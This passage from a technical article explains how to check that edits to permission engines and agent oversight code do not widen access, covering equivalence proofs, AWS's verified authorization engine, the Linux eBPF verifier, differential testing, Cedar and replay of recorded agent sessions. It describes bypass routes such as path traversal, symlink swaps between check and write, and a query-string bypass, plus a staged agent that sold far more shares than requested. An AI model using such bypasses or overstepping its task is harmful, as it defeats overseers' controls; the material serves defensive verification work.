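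The simplification can also cause false alarms. Suppose the new engine skips `simplify` for any path with no dots or repeated slashes, because the function would return such a path unchanged. The solver's constraints on S don't include this fact, so it can report a false counterexample in which S turns `/work/a` into `/etc/a`, and the old engine refuses the write while the new one allows it. Someone has to prove separately that `simplify` leaves these paths unchanged and add that fact to the constraints.

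Loops need another step because they can repeat any number of times. `simplify`, for example, goes through a path one directory at a time, however many there are. The checker rewrites the loop as a function that handles one directory and then calls itself on the rest. It assumes that these inner calls give equal results in both versions and checks that one step preserves the equality. This argument is sound for runs that finish, because they have a last call, and equality can be shown for that call and then for each earlier one.

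This is easy when both loops read the path from left to right. But the new version might read from right to left, counting double dots and skipping that many directories. The final results can then be identical even though the partial results don't match midway through the loops. Somebody has to find a relation between the partial results, much as one has to find a simulation for a policy with state.

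### Asking only whether the new version allows more

*SymDiff* (Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2012) describes a tool that compares programs in Boogie, an intermediate language designed for verification. Translators to Boogie exist for C, C# and x86 machine code, so the tool works for several languages.

In differential assertion checking, Lahiri and McMillan's group used SymDiff to ask a one-sided question. An assertion is a condition that should hold at some point in a program. The new version has a differential error if, for some input, the old version can finish with every assertion satisfied and the new one can finish having violated one. The method combines the two versions into one program that an ordinary verifier can check. Applied to permissions, the combined program would look like this:

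```
give both engines the same request and the same starting state
old = old_engine(request)
new = new_engine(request)
assert: if new is "allow", then old is "allow"
```

An input that violates the last line is a witness. Like partial equivalence, the check does not cover requests on which an engine never finishes.

The functions inside the engines don't have to be equal either. *Mutual Summaries*, by Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, lets developers state other relations between a function and its replacement. Suppose `is_protected` recognizes the paths under `/work/.git/`, and its new version also recognizes `/work/secrets/`. The two versions are not equal, but the checker can use the fact that the new one protects every path the old one did. If `decide` refuses every protected path and is otherwise unchanged, the new engine allows nothing that the old one refused.

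Lahiri and colleagues also use the method to compare which parts of memory two programs access. Their example is a C function that copies text until it reaches the end of the text or a size limit. The old version reads the next character before checking the limit, and the new version checks the limit first. Proving the new version safe by itself would require facts about the sizes of the memory areas. Instead, they put the assertion `Valid(address)` before each access and leave `Valid` undefined. The tool can then prove that the new version accesses no address that the old one didn't. The reverse does not hold, and the tool finds a counterexample in which the limit is zero and the address of the text is not valid.

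An undefined condition of this kind could also go before each operation that opens a file in an enforcement engine. The check would then test whether the new engine opens any file that the old one did not, as sudo 1.9.14 did. But in sudo's case, system libraries opened the files, so the checker would have needed their code or an accurate model of them.

The same difficulty arises with every system call, a program's request to the operating system. When outside input affects a program, Lahiri and colleagues give both versions the same arbitrary series of answers. Suppose the old engine tests whether a path is a symbolic link during the check and again just before writing, while the new engine tests once and reuses the result. If the model assumes that the result never changes, the engines look equivalent, but an attacker who replaces the file with a link between the check and the write can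 get past only the new one.

Multithreaded programs are harder still to prove equivalent. The order in which their threads run can change the output, so under the usual definition such a program isn't equivalent to itself (Chaki, Gurfinkel and Strichman, 2012). One thread can also change data that another is using, which makes it much harder to prove functions equal one pair at a time. An engine avoids most of these problems if its decision function handles one request at a time and receives everything it needs as input.

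### How AWS replaced its authorization engine

AWS's authorization engine reads customers' policies and decides whether to allow each request to more than 200 cloud services. It runs over a billion times a second. In *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues (2025) describe how Amazon replaced it with a new engine meant to make the same decisions. They believe the project is the first of its kind at such a scale.

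The old engine was written in Java and had been in use for about a decade. Each change went through automated tests, several rounds of code review, and checks by a central security team and outside penetration testers. Even so, the engineers found it increasingly hard to convince themselves that a complex change was safe, and in 2019 they decided they needed stronger evidence.

The team first considered proving the Java code correct, but the available tools did not handle its exceptions and changing data structures well. They instead wrote a new engine in Dafny, a language whose built-in verifier uses SMT solvers to check proofs about programs, and compiled it to Java. The project took four years. A third of the effort went into specification, proofs and code, a third into the compiler, and a third into testing.

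The engineers read the old code and its documentation, wrote a specification of what the engine did, and proved that the new engine met it. They did not prove the old and new programs equivalent. Only testing could show whether the specification described the old engine correctly, so they made the specification executable. At first Dafny couldn't produce the Java that the tests required, so they spent two months writing a temporary copy of the specification in Scala.

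The top level of the specification is short because it only states how AWS combines allow and deny statements. Most of the difficulty is in defining when a statement matches a request, which can depend on text patterns, dates and network addresses.

The new engine has a faster version of each function in the specification, with a proof that both versions return the same value on every input. For example, the specification's function for matching text against a pattern with stars is a few lines long but can take exponential time. The production version's time grows with the square of the length, but it needed 220 lines of Dafny, half of which exist only to help the verifier.

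The engineers wrote 11,570 lines of specification and proof for 2,751 lines of implementation. Another 1,557 lines describe how Java's standard library behaves, and the proofs assume these descriptions are correct. The engineers also proved 52 lemmas about the specification itself. One shows that a matching deny always overrides an allow, and another that two stars in a row mean the same as one. A failed lemma would have revealed either a mistake in the specification or unexpected behavior in the old engine.

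The engineers then generated policies and requests automatically and ran them through both the specification and the old engine. A random request hardly ever matches a random policy, so the engine would have refused nearly all of them without running most of its code. To avoid this, the engineers wrote generators that made matches likely. After about three person-months, the tests covered 83% of instructions and 72% of branches and had found 13 differences between an early version of the specification and the old engine.

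In 2023, the new engine ran in shadow mode, deciding live requests alongside the old engine while only the old engine's answers took effect. The engineers began with 0.1% of requests and slowly increased the share to 100%. Over eight versions of the new engine, they found seven more mismatches.

One mismatch arose because the old engine kept milliseconds in dates and the new one didn't. The engineers had dropped them deliberately, since policy changes can take seconds to spread across the cloud anyway. For example, if a policy allows access up to and including 12:00:00, the old engine refuses a request that arrives 400 milliseconds later, but an engine that drops milliseconds allows it. Other mismatches involved unusual patterns and the representation of Unicode text.

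The eighth version of the new engine made the same decisions as the old one on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of AWS traffic at a billion requests a second. Amazon launched it in early 2024 and kept the old engine running as the shadow for a month. The engineers found no differences in that time, so they switched the old engine off. The new engine is about three times as fast.

All seven mismatches found in shadow mode came from mistakes or gaps in the specification, not from faulty proofs or tools. The proofs correctly showed that the new engine met this slightly wrong specification, so without the tests, the millisecond error would have reached customers in a fully verified program. Anyone replacing an agent's permission engine should expect similar specification errors and put much of the effort into finding out what the old engine does.

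The tests can also miss the unusual requests an attacker would look for, because live traffic consists mostly of requests from ordinary customers. If the old and new engines agree on 10¹⁵ requests, they are very unlikely to differ on common ones, but a mistake in the specification could still affect a request too unusual to appear among them.

Now that the specification has passed these tests, developers who want to make the engine faster only have to prove that the new code meets it. They did this several times during shadow testing and never saw an optimization change a decision. If they add a feature, they can prove that the revised specification is compatible with the old one before writing the code. The large initial effort therefore makes most sense for an engine that people expect to keep changing.

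The proof doesn't cover the compiler that turns the verified Dafny program into the Java program that runs. Amazon's engineers built their own compiler so that colleagues who didn't know Dafny could review readable Java. They tested it against Dafny's standard compilers on random programs and fixed several bugs. In Cedar, the link between the Lean model and the Rust engine is similarly unproved.

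### Proofs that break

A proof is brittle if it stops working after an apparently unrelated change. The SMT solver searches for a proof using rules of thumb, so a new solver version or an extra definition elsewhere can send the search in an unproductive direction. The theorem is still true, but the verifier can no longer prove it within its limits.

As the AWS project grew, most changes to the code or its environment broke at least one proof, which delayed deployment by up to 14 days. For oversight code, such a delay could hold up an urgent security fix. It also gives developers a reason to bypass the proof, and it would be hard to tell whether they had bypassed a proof that broke on a correct change or one that failed because the change was wrong.

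Chakarov and colleagues measured brittleness by running the solver with different random seeds and comparing how much work it did each time. Large variation was a sign that the proof might soon fail. At the worst point, the measure flagged 41 conditions that the verifier had to prove. The engineers moved all verification to one standard environment, which also cut the time per run from 30 minutes to less than ten. They also blocked changes that made proofs much less stable.

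The engineers also rewrote the worst proofs. By default, the solver can use every definition in scope, so it can waste time on irrelevant ones. The engineers hid definitions and revealed them only where a proof needed them. This reduced the number of brittle conditions from 41 to four, but the proofs in the text-processing module grew from 300 lines to 1,100.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Sometimes a change to an enforcement engine is meant to make it accept more requests. Linux lets users load small programs, called eBPF programs, into the kernel for tasks such as filtering network traffic and controlling access. The eBPF verifier first checks each program and rejects it unless it can establish that the program is safe. Each program is effectively one request, and wrongly accepting one can give an attacker control of the kernel.

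The verifier can't run a program on every possible input, so it estimates a range for the number in each register, a small storage slot in the processor. *Comparing the Precision of Abstract Operators in the eBPF Verifier* (Shachnai, Vishwanathan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that keeps only the last two binary digits of a number and uses the result to select a byte from an array of four. The result must be between 0 and 3, so the program is safe, but the verifier would reject it if it estimated a range from 0 to 8.

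Kernel developers therefore keep making the estimates more precise. Each improvement lets users load more programs, so a no-widening check would reject every useful change. The verifier instead needs soundness, an absolute property meaning that the true value always lies in the estimated range. An estimate of 0 to 2 would be narrower than the correct one and let more programs through, including one that reads past the end of a three-byte array when the value is 3.

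One such improvement entered Linux in version 5.7-rc1, a test release. The verifier had been rejecting valid programs because it couldn't track 32-bit calculations properly, and programmers were using workarounds described as "all very ugly" in the Linux kernel's *bpf* commit message. The new code tracked 32-bit ranges explicitly. According to NVD's *CVE-2021-3490* (2021), it updated them incorrectly for the bitwise operations AND and OR, and a later commit introduced the same kind of fault for XOR. An attacker could use these faults to read and write kernel memory and run arbitrary code. Developers fixed them in version 5.13-rc4.

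The Agni project at Rutgers University checks this part of the verifier automatically (Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, *Verifying the Verifier*, 2023). Agni translates the C code of each kernel version into formulas. For every operation, it uses an SMT solver to search for inputs that lie within their estimated ranges but produce a result outside its estimated range. If the solver finds any, Agni tries to build a short eBPF program that triggers the fault.

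The results show how the verifier's quality changed over time. Each violation below is one operation that gives a wrong estimate in one of the verifier's five ways of describing a value.

| Kernel version | Violations |
|---|---|
| 4.14 | 21 |
| 5.5 | 30 |
| 5.7-rc1 | 99 |
| 5.7 | 67 |
| 5.12 | 62 |
| 5.13 to 5.19 | 0 |

The number more than tripled between kernel 5.5 and the release that introduced the 32-bit code. Agni found 27 previously unreported bugs, which unrelated changes had since fixed. It produced a program of at most three instructions for about 97% of the violations, and the team ran these programs on the affected kernels to confirm the faults.

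The first version of Agni's specification was too strict. With it, Agni flagged six operations in Linux 5.19, but only for combinations of ranges that the verifier never passes to them. All the operations share a step that refines the ranges first, and once the researchers included that step, the violations in recent versions disappeared. A proof about an engine, like a proof about a policy with state, has to exclude situations that can't occur.

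Agni originally took hours or weeks to check a kernel. By the time of a 2024 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, its developers had cut this to minutes in most cases by splitting the problem into smaller parts, and were running it regularly on several kernel versions. According to Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni*, it is now part of the kernel's automated checks.

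Agni covers only the range analysis, which in version 5.19 was about 2,100 lines of code. The 2023 study could check multiplication only for 8-bit numbers, because the solver ran out of time on 64-bit ones. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) calls a proof of the whole verifier an open problem, made harder by the many changes in every kernel release.

Agni's proofs now extend to Linux 7.1-rc1, but the specification left out one kind of fault. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives the example of a register that always contains 15 and a branch that runs only if the register is at most 10, so the branch can never run. An older version of the verifier analyzed the branch anyway and computed a range with a minimum of 15 and a maximum of 10. It then replaced the range with "any value" and continued,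 so it could reject the program because of code that would never run.

Soundness means that every value that can occur lies in the estimated range. No value can occur on a dead branch, so soundness holds there whatever the verifier does. The fault didn't let unsafe programs run, but in one incident it made the kernel reject valid programs from the networking software Cilium after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of machines lost its connections.

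A proposed extension would let users supply a proof when the verifier's own estimates are too rough. The kernel would then only need to check the proof, which takes about 5,000 lines of C. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (*Keel*, 2026) found 13 bugs in that checker while writing a formal description of it. For some proof steps, the kernel accepted whatever conclusion the user had written without checking it, so a forged proof could get an unsafe program past a safety check.

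Cai and colleagues wrote a replacement checker in C. They specified it in Lean, proved that the specification accepts only valid arguments, and proved that the C code refines the specification. In tests on 1,891 proofs, the replacement accepted everything the old checker accepted, plus 16 valid proofs that the old one had rejected. It also rejected the forged proofs, which the old checker had accepted. Each checker therefore accepts some proofs that the other rejects, and a comparison with the old version alone would have shown a widening. The soundness proof gives a reason to accept the 16 additional proofs, provided that the C compiler and the part of the verifier that states what needs proving are correct.

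### What proofs cost now

The traditional example of how much work verification takes is seL4, an operating system kernel that took 20 person-years to verify. Its first version needed about 20 lines of proof for each line of code, compared with nearly five for the AWS engine, including the descriptions of Java's library.

Language models have since greatly reduced the effort of writing proofs. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic reports on a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs. Some of these properties are narrow. For a library for RISC-V chips, for example, the proofs show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Proving that an engine makes the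 same decisions as its predecessor is a larger task, so the comparison with seL4 exaggerates how much effort language models save.

Making proofs easier to write should also make their brittleness less of a burden, since a model can repair a broken proof and the verifier can check the repair. It helps less with the specification. A computer can confirm that a proof establishes a theorem, but somebody still has to make sure that the theorem describes the old engine, which is where the AWS engineers found their mistakes.

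Rewriting software has become cheaper too. GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the program that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026). One engineer, supported by a team, did most of the work with AI agents and put the AI bill at about $120,000. These figures are not evidence that the new program refuses the same requests as the old one.

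A team doing such a port could make the proof far smaller by keeping permission decisions in a separate component. AWS's new engine has only 3,303 lines of Java code. But the comparison must also include the code that calls this component. The Codex sandbox bug came from such code, so a proof about the sandbox functions alone could have missed it.

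## Differential testing: running old and new versions on generated requests

Differential testing gives two versions of a program the same inputs and reports every difference in their outputs. A team can use it on the code around its permission component without being able to prove anything about that code. The method needs no specification and works on a whole engine, even if the two versions are written in different programming languages.

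McKeeman (1998) described the method in *Differential Testing for Software* after using it on C compilers at the computer maker DIGITAL. A computer can easily generate millions of test programs, but someone would normally have to work out what each one should do. Differential testing avoids this by running the same program through several compilers. If one gives a different result, it may have a bug. McKeeman also suggested using the method when a new compiler replaces an old one and has to reproduce its behavior, right or wrong. Gulzar, Zhu and Han report in *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* that engineers at Google also run the same input through two versions of their code, because traditional test cases don't scale to a codebase of billions of lines.

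In an ordinary test, a person writes the input and the expected answer, as our developer's colleague did with three paths. In a differential test, the expected answer comes from the old version, so the number of tests depends on computer time. Unlike an equivalence proof, a differential test covers only the inputs it runs.

### The procedure

To check whether an edit widens what an agent may do, a tester can proceed as follows:

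1. Generate a request, together with the policy, files, time of day and history that the decision may depend on.
2. Give each version its own copy of all this and record its answer (deny, ask or allow). If a version crashes or hangs, record what the runtime would do next.
3. If the new answer is more permissive than the old one, report the request as a witness.
4. If the new answer is less permissive, put the request on a separate list.
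5. Repeat until the time runs out.

Only step 3 raises an alarm about widening, but somebody should still read the list from step 4, because an unexpected refusal can be part of a mistake that also allows too much. For example, an engine that mixes up two users refuses one and allows the other. After a refactoring, the list should be empty, because the developer meant to leave behavior unchanged. After a security fix, it should contain requests that used the hole the developer meant to close, and none of the users' ordinary work.

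When an engine keeps state, a difference on one request can cause false alarms on later ones. If the new version refuses an email that the old one sends, for example, only the old version has used up part of its quota. The tester should then return both versions to their state before that request and try another.

Which differences should raise an alarm also depends on what the team is testing. If a team tests only `is_protected`, the function that recognizes forbidden paths, a difference is dangerous when the old version recognized a path as forbidden and the new one doesn't.

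An agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements are new permissions or new refusals, which have very different consequences. *Reparo* (2026) compared access policies written by language models with the existing policies in 20 software projects, using the same 1,450 requests for both. Claude Sonnet 5's policies matched the projects' decisions on 86.5% of requests. The remaining 196 or so could all be new permissions, all be new refusals, or be a mixture.

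The method also works when only the configuration changes. *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) uses the original program to test its own new settings and flags changes with a large impact. Administrators change settings too often for a separate model or list of expected answers to stay up to date. Cerbos, which makes an authorization engine, recommends that some customers upgrading to version 0.55.0 do the same check manually, by comparing the database query plans that the old and new versions produce for typical requests.

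Randomly generated witnesses are often long and confusing. McKeeman's system shortened them automatically by deleting a statement or simplifying a constant, rerunning the test, and keeping the shorter program if it still exposed the problem. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, often after 10,000 or more compilations. For our rule, deleting characters from `/workqz.f/b` would eventually leave `/work`, which a developer might dismiss because it is a directory, so the original witness is worth keeping too.

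### Choosing the requests

The requests a generator produces largely determine what the method can find. Suppose it makes random paths of at least six characters from an alphabet of 28: the lowercase letters, the slash and the dot. About one path in 17 million (28⁵) begins with `/work`. The old and new rules disagree on these paths unless the next character is a slash, which happens one time in 28. The tester therefore needs about 18 million draws, on average, to find the fault in the tidied rule.

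A fast computer can do that, but each further character multiplies the work by 28. The developer's first attempted fix left the exception for git with two slashes, and a witness against that version has to begin with `/work/.git/`. A random path begins that way about once in 8 quadrillion draws, which would take more than 260 years at a million paths a second.

Now suppose the generator starts from `/work/a`, which both versions allow, and replaces one randomly chosen character with another. Both versions refuse the resulting path if the change is in the first five characters, and both allow it if the change is in the last. Replacing the second slash produces a path such as `/workxa`, which only the new version allows. The path has seven characters, so this generator finds the fault about one time in seven, or about 2.5 million times as often as the first generator.

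Replacing one character of `/work/a` would never reveal the fault in the attempted repair, because it can't produce a path inside `/work/.git/`. The generator also needs starting points that the old version refuses, such as `/work/.git/config`, which would reveal the fault without being changed.

Testers can choose such starting points systematically by taking values from both sides of each condition in a policy. *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026) does this by having a language model list, for each factor in a policy, the policy's own value and values just inside the boundary, just outside it and clearly outside it. The colleague who approved the tidied rule tried `/work/report.txt`, which is inside, and `/etc/passwd`, which is clearly outside, but nothing just outside, such as `/workshop/a`.

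Coverage guidance helps when nobody knows where the boundaries are. A coverage-guided tool records which parts of the program each input reaches. When an input reaches something new, the tool keeps it and tries further changes to it. Suppose the engine compares a path with `/work` one character at a time, and the tool can detect how far each comparison gets. Starting from a random seven-character path, the tool needs about 196 tries (7 positions × 28 possible characters) to get the first character right. Repeating this for the other four characters produces a path that begins with `/work` after roughly a thousand tries in total. If the tool can detect only whether the whole comparison succeeded, it can't build on partial matches. The tool should measure coverage in both versions, because a check that the developer deleted exists only in the old one.

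When developers rewrite an engine, the tests need generated policies as well as requests, because each user has different rules. Suppose there are 100 users, 100 actions and 100 files, and a policy allows one user to perform one action on one file. A random request has a one-in-a-million chance of matching this policy. If the generator instead copies each field from the policy half the time, about one request in eight matches. Matches matter because every witness is a request that the new version allows (or at least sends to a person), so a run in which the new engine refuses everything cannot find one, however many requests it covers.

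McKeeman's team built its C programs at seven levels of quality, from random characters to programs resembling real ones. Random characters rarely got past the first stage of a compiler. The first interesting differences appeared at the fourth level, where every name had a declaration and every expression had a valid type. But one of the lower levels did reveal a compiler that crashed on a long line. McKeeman also warned about inputs that testers forget, such as command-line options and configuration files. The first test with randomly generated options found a compiler that could no longer compile its own header files.

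### How AWS tests Cedar

AWS maintains two versions of the core of Cedar, its authorization language. Applications use the Rust engine, and the developers also keep a short, readable model in Lean. *How We Built Cedar* reports that the model has 1,673 lines and the corresponding Rust code has 11,579. The team proves properties of the model, such as that it denies a request whenever a forbid rule applies. The model also runs, so it can supply the expected answers for testing the engine. The model takes a median of 6 microseconds to decide a request, compared with 10 for the engine.

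The team decided against putting the Lean program itself into production because few developers know Lean, the language lacks many useful libraries, and faults in the generated C code would be hard to trace. In 2024 it also judged that the tools for proving Rust code correct were too limited. It therefore uses testing to connect the proofs to the program that customers run.

The main generator first creates a schema, then users and resources that fit it, and finally policies and requests that refer to them. If it created these independently, most policies would mention things that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise error-handling code. SoS-VO's *Verification-Guided Development of the Cedar Authorization Language* explains that the fuzzing tool itself changes only random strings of bits, which largely handwritten code turns into policies and requests.

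A second generator can also produce conditions with type errors. The team hoped that, with coverage guidance, it would produce enough valid conditions to replace the first generator, but it didn't, so they use both. Even when the tests reached every line, many inputs only triggered error handling. In a typical run of the main generator, 35.5% of the conditions were just "true" or "false". A third generator, which builds expressions of many types, reduced this to 9.7%.

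In 2024, each kind of test ran for six hours a day. *Verifying Cedar Policy's correctness with property-based and differential response testing* (Käldström, 2026) describes nightly runs of about 12 hours, and *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports about 100 million tests a night. The team also saves a reduced set of generated tests and runs it whenever the code changes. These tests caught errors in a new version of the text-pattern code before the nightly run could.

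According to AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development*, no new version of Cedar is released unless its model, proofs and differential tests are up to date. Käldström adds that the tests must pass, and that a new feature keeps its "experimental" label until it has a Lean model and both kinds of test.

The other kind is property-based testing, which checks a general rule on random inputs without a second program to compare against. For example, if the software prints a policy as text and reads it back, the result should be the same policy. *How We Built Cedar* lists the bugs that each method found:

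| Method | Part of Cedar | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted proofs | Validator | 4 |
| Differential testing | Evaluator and authorizer | 6 |
| Differential testing | Validator | 4 |
| Property-based testing | Parser | 6 |
| Property-based testing | Formatter | 2 |
| Property-based testing | Validator | 3 |

Testing thus found 21 bugs and the proofs found four. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, counts 25 from differential testing, and Torlak's talk gave 26 for testing, but the paper describes each of its 21 bugs.

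Some of the ten differences between model and engine were not mistakes in the engine. In one, the model wrongly rejected `::`, a valid internet address. In another, the model and engine measured the length of a string in different units. An "é" can count as one character or two bytes, so neither answer was clearly wrong. The team dropped the feature because it confused people.

The paper also lists nine bugs that testing missed. One was an endless loop in the validator, which the developers found when they tried to prove that the validator always finishes. The inputs that trigger the loop were too rare for the generators to find. Two more bugs were in the evaluator. One of these affected the `in` operator, which determines whether a user belongs to a group, so an error there could give somebody a whole group's permissions. The generators had never produced an input that exposed it. The other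 six involved malformed policies or schemas, which the generators didn't systematically produce, and functions that no test called.

Two later vulnerabilities were in code that connects Cedar to other software. GitLab's *CVE-2026-49473* (2026) describes a component for the web framework Express that, in some circumstances, chose which Cedar action to check using the full web address, including the query string after the question mark. Express used only the path to choose which code to run, so an attacker could bypass the check by changing the query string. OSV's *CVE-2026-55772* (2026) reports that the Java version of Cedar could confuse an ordinary data record with an entity, such as a user, when passing a request to the Rust engine.

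In both cases the engine could decide correctly on the request it received, but the request was wrong. Cedar's security documentation makes developers responsible for normalizing input before they call the engine. For our rule, that would include simplifying `/work/../etc/passwd` to `/etc/passwd`. Anyone testing an agent's permissions should therefore generate tool calls in the form the model writes them and run them through all the code, up to the point where a file would change.

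Cedar's tests also don't directly check whether a change widens permissions, because they compare the new engine with the model rather than with the previous engine. The model can stand in for the old version if developers only make the engine faster, since the model stays the same. But if they change the model and the engine together, the two may agree on a permission that neither used to grant, so the team would also have to compare the new model with the old one.

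### What follows from finding no difference

If a tester draws n independent requests and finds no witness, then with 95% confidence, witnesses make up less than about 3/n of the requests the generator produces. For 10 million requests, the limit is 3 in 10 million. But the tidied `/work` rule would pass a test of 10 million random paths 57% of the time. The limit would still be correct, but it would be of little use against an attacker, who doesn't draw paths at random and can type `/workshop/a`.

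Both versions may also contain the same fault. If both allow `/work/../etc/passwd`, the change has not widened access, although neither version is safe. But sharing code between the versions can hide a real widening. Suppose the edit updates the library that the engine uses to simplify paths, and the updated library no longer resolves double dots. If the tester runs both engines with the updated library, both allow a write to `/work/../etc/passwd` and the test finds no difference, so the old engine has to run with the old library.

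The generator may be unable to form some requests. For example, our alphabet of 28 characters has no capital letters. On a Mac, file names are case-insensitive by default, so `/work/.GIT/config` is the same file as `/work/.git/config`. If the old version converted paths to lowercase before checking them and a developer removed that step, the agent could change git's configuration by writing to the first path, and no number of tests with this alphabet would detect it.

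Time causes similar problems. If an engine reads the computer's clock, a test that runs at noon never shows what happens to a permission that expires at midnight, so the tester should supply the time as part of the input. The tests also need dates close to when a permission starts or expires. Käldström credits Cedar's millions of saved tests with making it feasible to rewrite the authorizer in Go. The security company Aikido (2026) later reported that versions 0.3.2 to 1.4.0 of the Go software applied time-zone offsets in the wrong direction, which could let somebody in too early or for too long. Reversing a two-hour offset moves a time by four hours, so a test of a rule with a deadline would reveal the error only if the deadline fell within those four hours.

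Hidden state is harder to cover because the tester has to generate whole sessions. When our developer replaced the flag for secret reads with a log of the last 100 requests, the shortest witness had 102 requests, so a generator that stops after 50 can't find it. Longer sessions may not help much. If one request in ten reads from `/work/secrets/`, the log nearly always contains a recent read, because the chance that 100 requests in a row include none is about one in 38,000. Making secret reads more common therefore hides the fault. The generator should vary the mix between sessions, so that in some of them the agent reads a secret once and never again. Recorded sessions can also supply such sequences, since a real agent may read a password at the start and then spend an hour on something else.

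## Golden traces: replaying recorded agent sessions after each change

A golden trace is a recorded sequence of requests, each paired with a decision that someone has agreed is right. After every change to the oversight code, a program replays the requests in order against the new version and reports each decision that differs from the agreed one.

An ordinary log can't serve as a golden trace unedited, because it records the engine's decisions, including its mistakes. If the `/work` engine once allowed a write to `/work/../etc/passwd`, the log lists that write as allowed. Whoever turns the session into a golden trace should change that label to "deny", so that the engine fails the test until a developer fixes it. Comparing the old and new versions would miss this fault, because both allow the write.

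A person also chooses the expected answer for a unit test, but the test usually checks one function on one invented input, as the colleague did with three paths. Replaying a golden trace runs a whole session through the whole engine, so it can reveal faults that depend on earlier requests, such as the trimmed log that lost its record of a password read once 100 more requests had followed.

### Recording a session

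A replay needs everything that influenced the original decision. For our rule, that means the tool call exactly as the model wrote it, the policy, the session's directory, the time, any symbolic links along the path and the engine's state. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) gives a similar list and adds that nobody can later vary a condition that the recording left out.

*Faramesh* (2026) describes a layer that decides on agents' actions and records each decision. Each entry contains a sequence number, the time, the decision, the policy version, and hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the action and the relevant state. It also contains a hash of the previous entry, so anyone who checks the chain can detect a deletion or alteration. If the team has also kept the actions and states themselves, the layer can re-evaluate an old action under a new policy without running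 the agent or any tool.

Faramesh converts each action to a standard form before deciding on it, and replays that form. This makes the replay stable but leaves the conversion untested. If a developer removed the step that simplifies paths, a record containing only the already simplified path `/etc/passwd` would still pass, so the trace should start from the text of the tool call.

The engine must also read the recorded time instead of the computer's clock. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, Liu (2026) replayed calls that agents had made in simulated email, banking and travel tasks. For 86 allowed calls, Liu could not confirm that the replay had rebuilt the original state because of clock values.

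Tool results need the same care when a later decision depends on them. *DNative-Twin* (2026) offers three options: reuse the recorded response, run the tool on a read-only copy, or substitute a stub that returns a declared result or failure. It logs every substitution as a possible cause of any difference. The agent-run recorder described in *NovaFabric* (2026) runs a step with side effects live only if the operator has permitted that kind of effect. Without this restriction, replaying a session in which an agent deleted files could delete them again.

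### Leaving the model out

Agent developers often use "golden" for a different kind of test. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes tests that rerun the agent on an old task and check that it calls the same tools in the same order and gives a similar answer. In the "mock" replay of *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), developers give a new model the tool results from an old investigation and check whether it reaches the same verdict. These tests help developers judge the model.

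Testing the oversight code requires fixed requests, so the agent's model doesn't run during replay. If the model ran, it might propose different actions each time, and nobody could tell whether a new decision came from the code or from a new request. A well-behaved model might also never attempt anything forbidden, which would leave the refusals untested. A monitor that is itself a model does have to run, and needs paired tests instead of exact replay.

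A replay test can also take too much from the recording. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) built tests from six staged failures, such as an agent that sold about $190,000 of shares when the request was for about $1,000. In each case, a guard inside the tool prevents the harm. When every result came from the recording, the tool never ran, so the test failed with or without the guard. When only the model's first reply came from the recording and the tool itself ran, the test failed without the guard and passed with it in all six cases. Chawla and Koul wrote the failures, guards and tests together and simulated the models, so the result confirms that the mechanism works but not how often it would find real faults.

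A replay also needs a rule for what to do after a decision changes. If the new version allows a write that the old one refused, a real agent would have acted differently from then on, so the rest of the recording no longer applies. A tester can stop there, or restore the recorded state and test the remaining requests anyway. Liu tried both with a version that approved everything the original had refused. When Liu stopped at the first difference in each session, 110 calls ran and four achieved an attacker's goal. When Liu ran every refused call from its recorded state, 241 calls ran and five achieved an attacker's goal. Restoring the state can find more of these calls, though some of the restored states might never arise under the new version.

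### Building the suite

The old engine's decisions can serve as a first draft of the labels. A person then has to check them, starting with requests that lie near a boundary or could do serious damage.

The suite also needs requests that the engine should refuse, and the team will have to write most of them. For our rule, these would include `/workshop/a`, `/work.bak/sales.csv`, `/work/.git/config` and `/work/../etc/passwd`.

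Every past permission bug should have a trace too. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of core workflows and previously observed failures, run whenever the model, prompts or documents change. In the trace for the Codex sandbox bug, a session would start in `/work` and the agent would ask to run a command in `/home/ann`. The test would pass only if that command could not write there.

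A trace of one incident tests only one input. Suppose a guard caps refunds at $100 and the recorded refund was for $50,000. If a later edit raises the cap to $10,000, the replay still passes. Two more traces, with refunds just below and just above $100, would catch the change.

The program should compare complete requests and decisions. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that two runs can call the same tools in the same order and still look up different customers. Side effects are also worth comparing, including the alerts the engine raises and, because of bugs like sudo's, the files it opens while deciding.

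### Policy Simulator and Scientist

Some cloud customers can replay their access logs with an existing tool. Google Cloud's *Policy Simulator for allow policies* describes a tool that retrieves the access attempts of the last 90 days and evaluates each under both the current policy and a proposed one. The tool lists the differences as access gained or revoked. Because it re-evaluates attempts under the current policy instead of using the logged outcomes, other policy changes made during those 90 days don't affect the results. When the tool lacks information, it reports access as "potentially" gained or revoked, or the result as "unknown".

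Google presents the tool as a way to make sure that nobody loses access they need. Logs suit that purpose well because they record the permissions people use. But the tool can report "Access gained" only if somebody tried the action during those 90 days. It also can't evaluate conditions in a policy, supports resources from only six services, and fails if there are more than 5,000 log entries.

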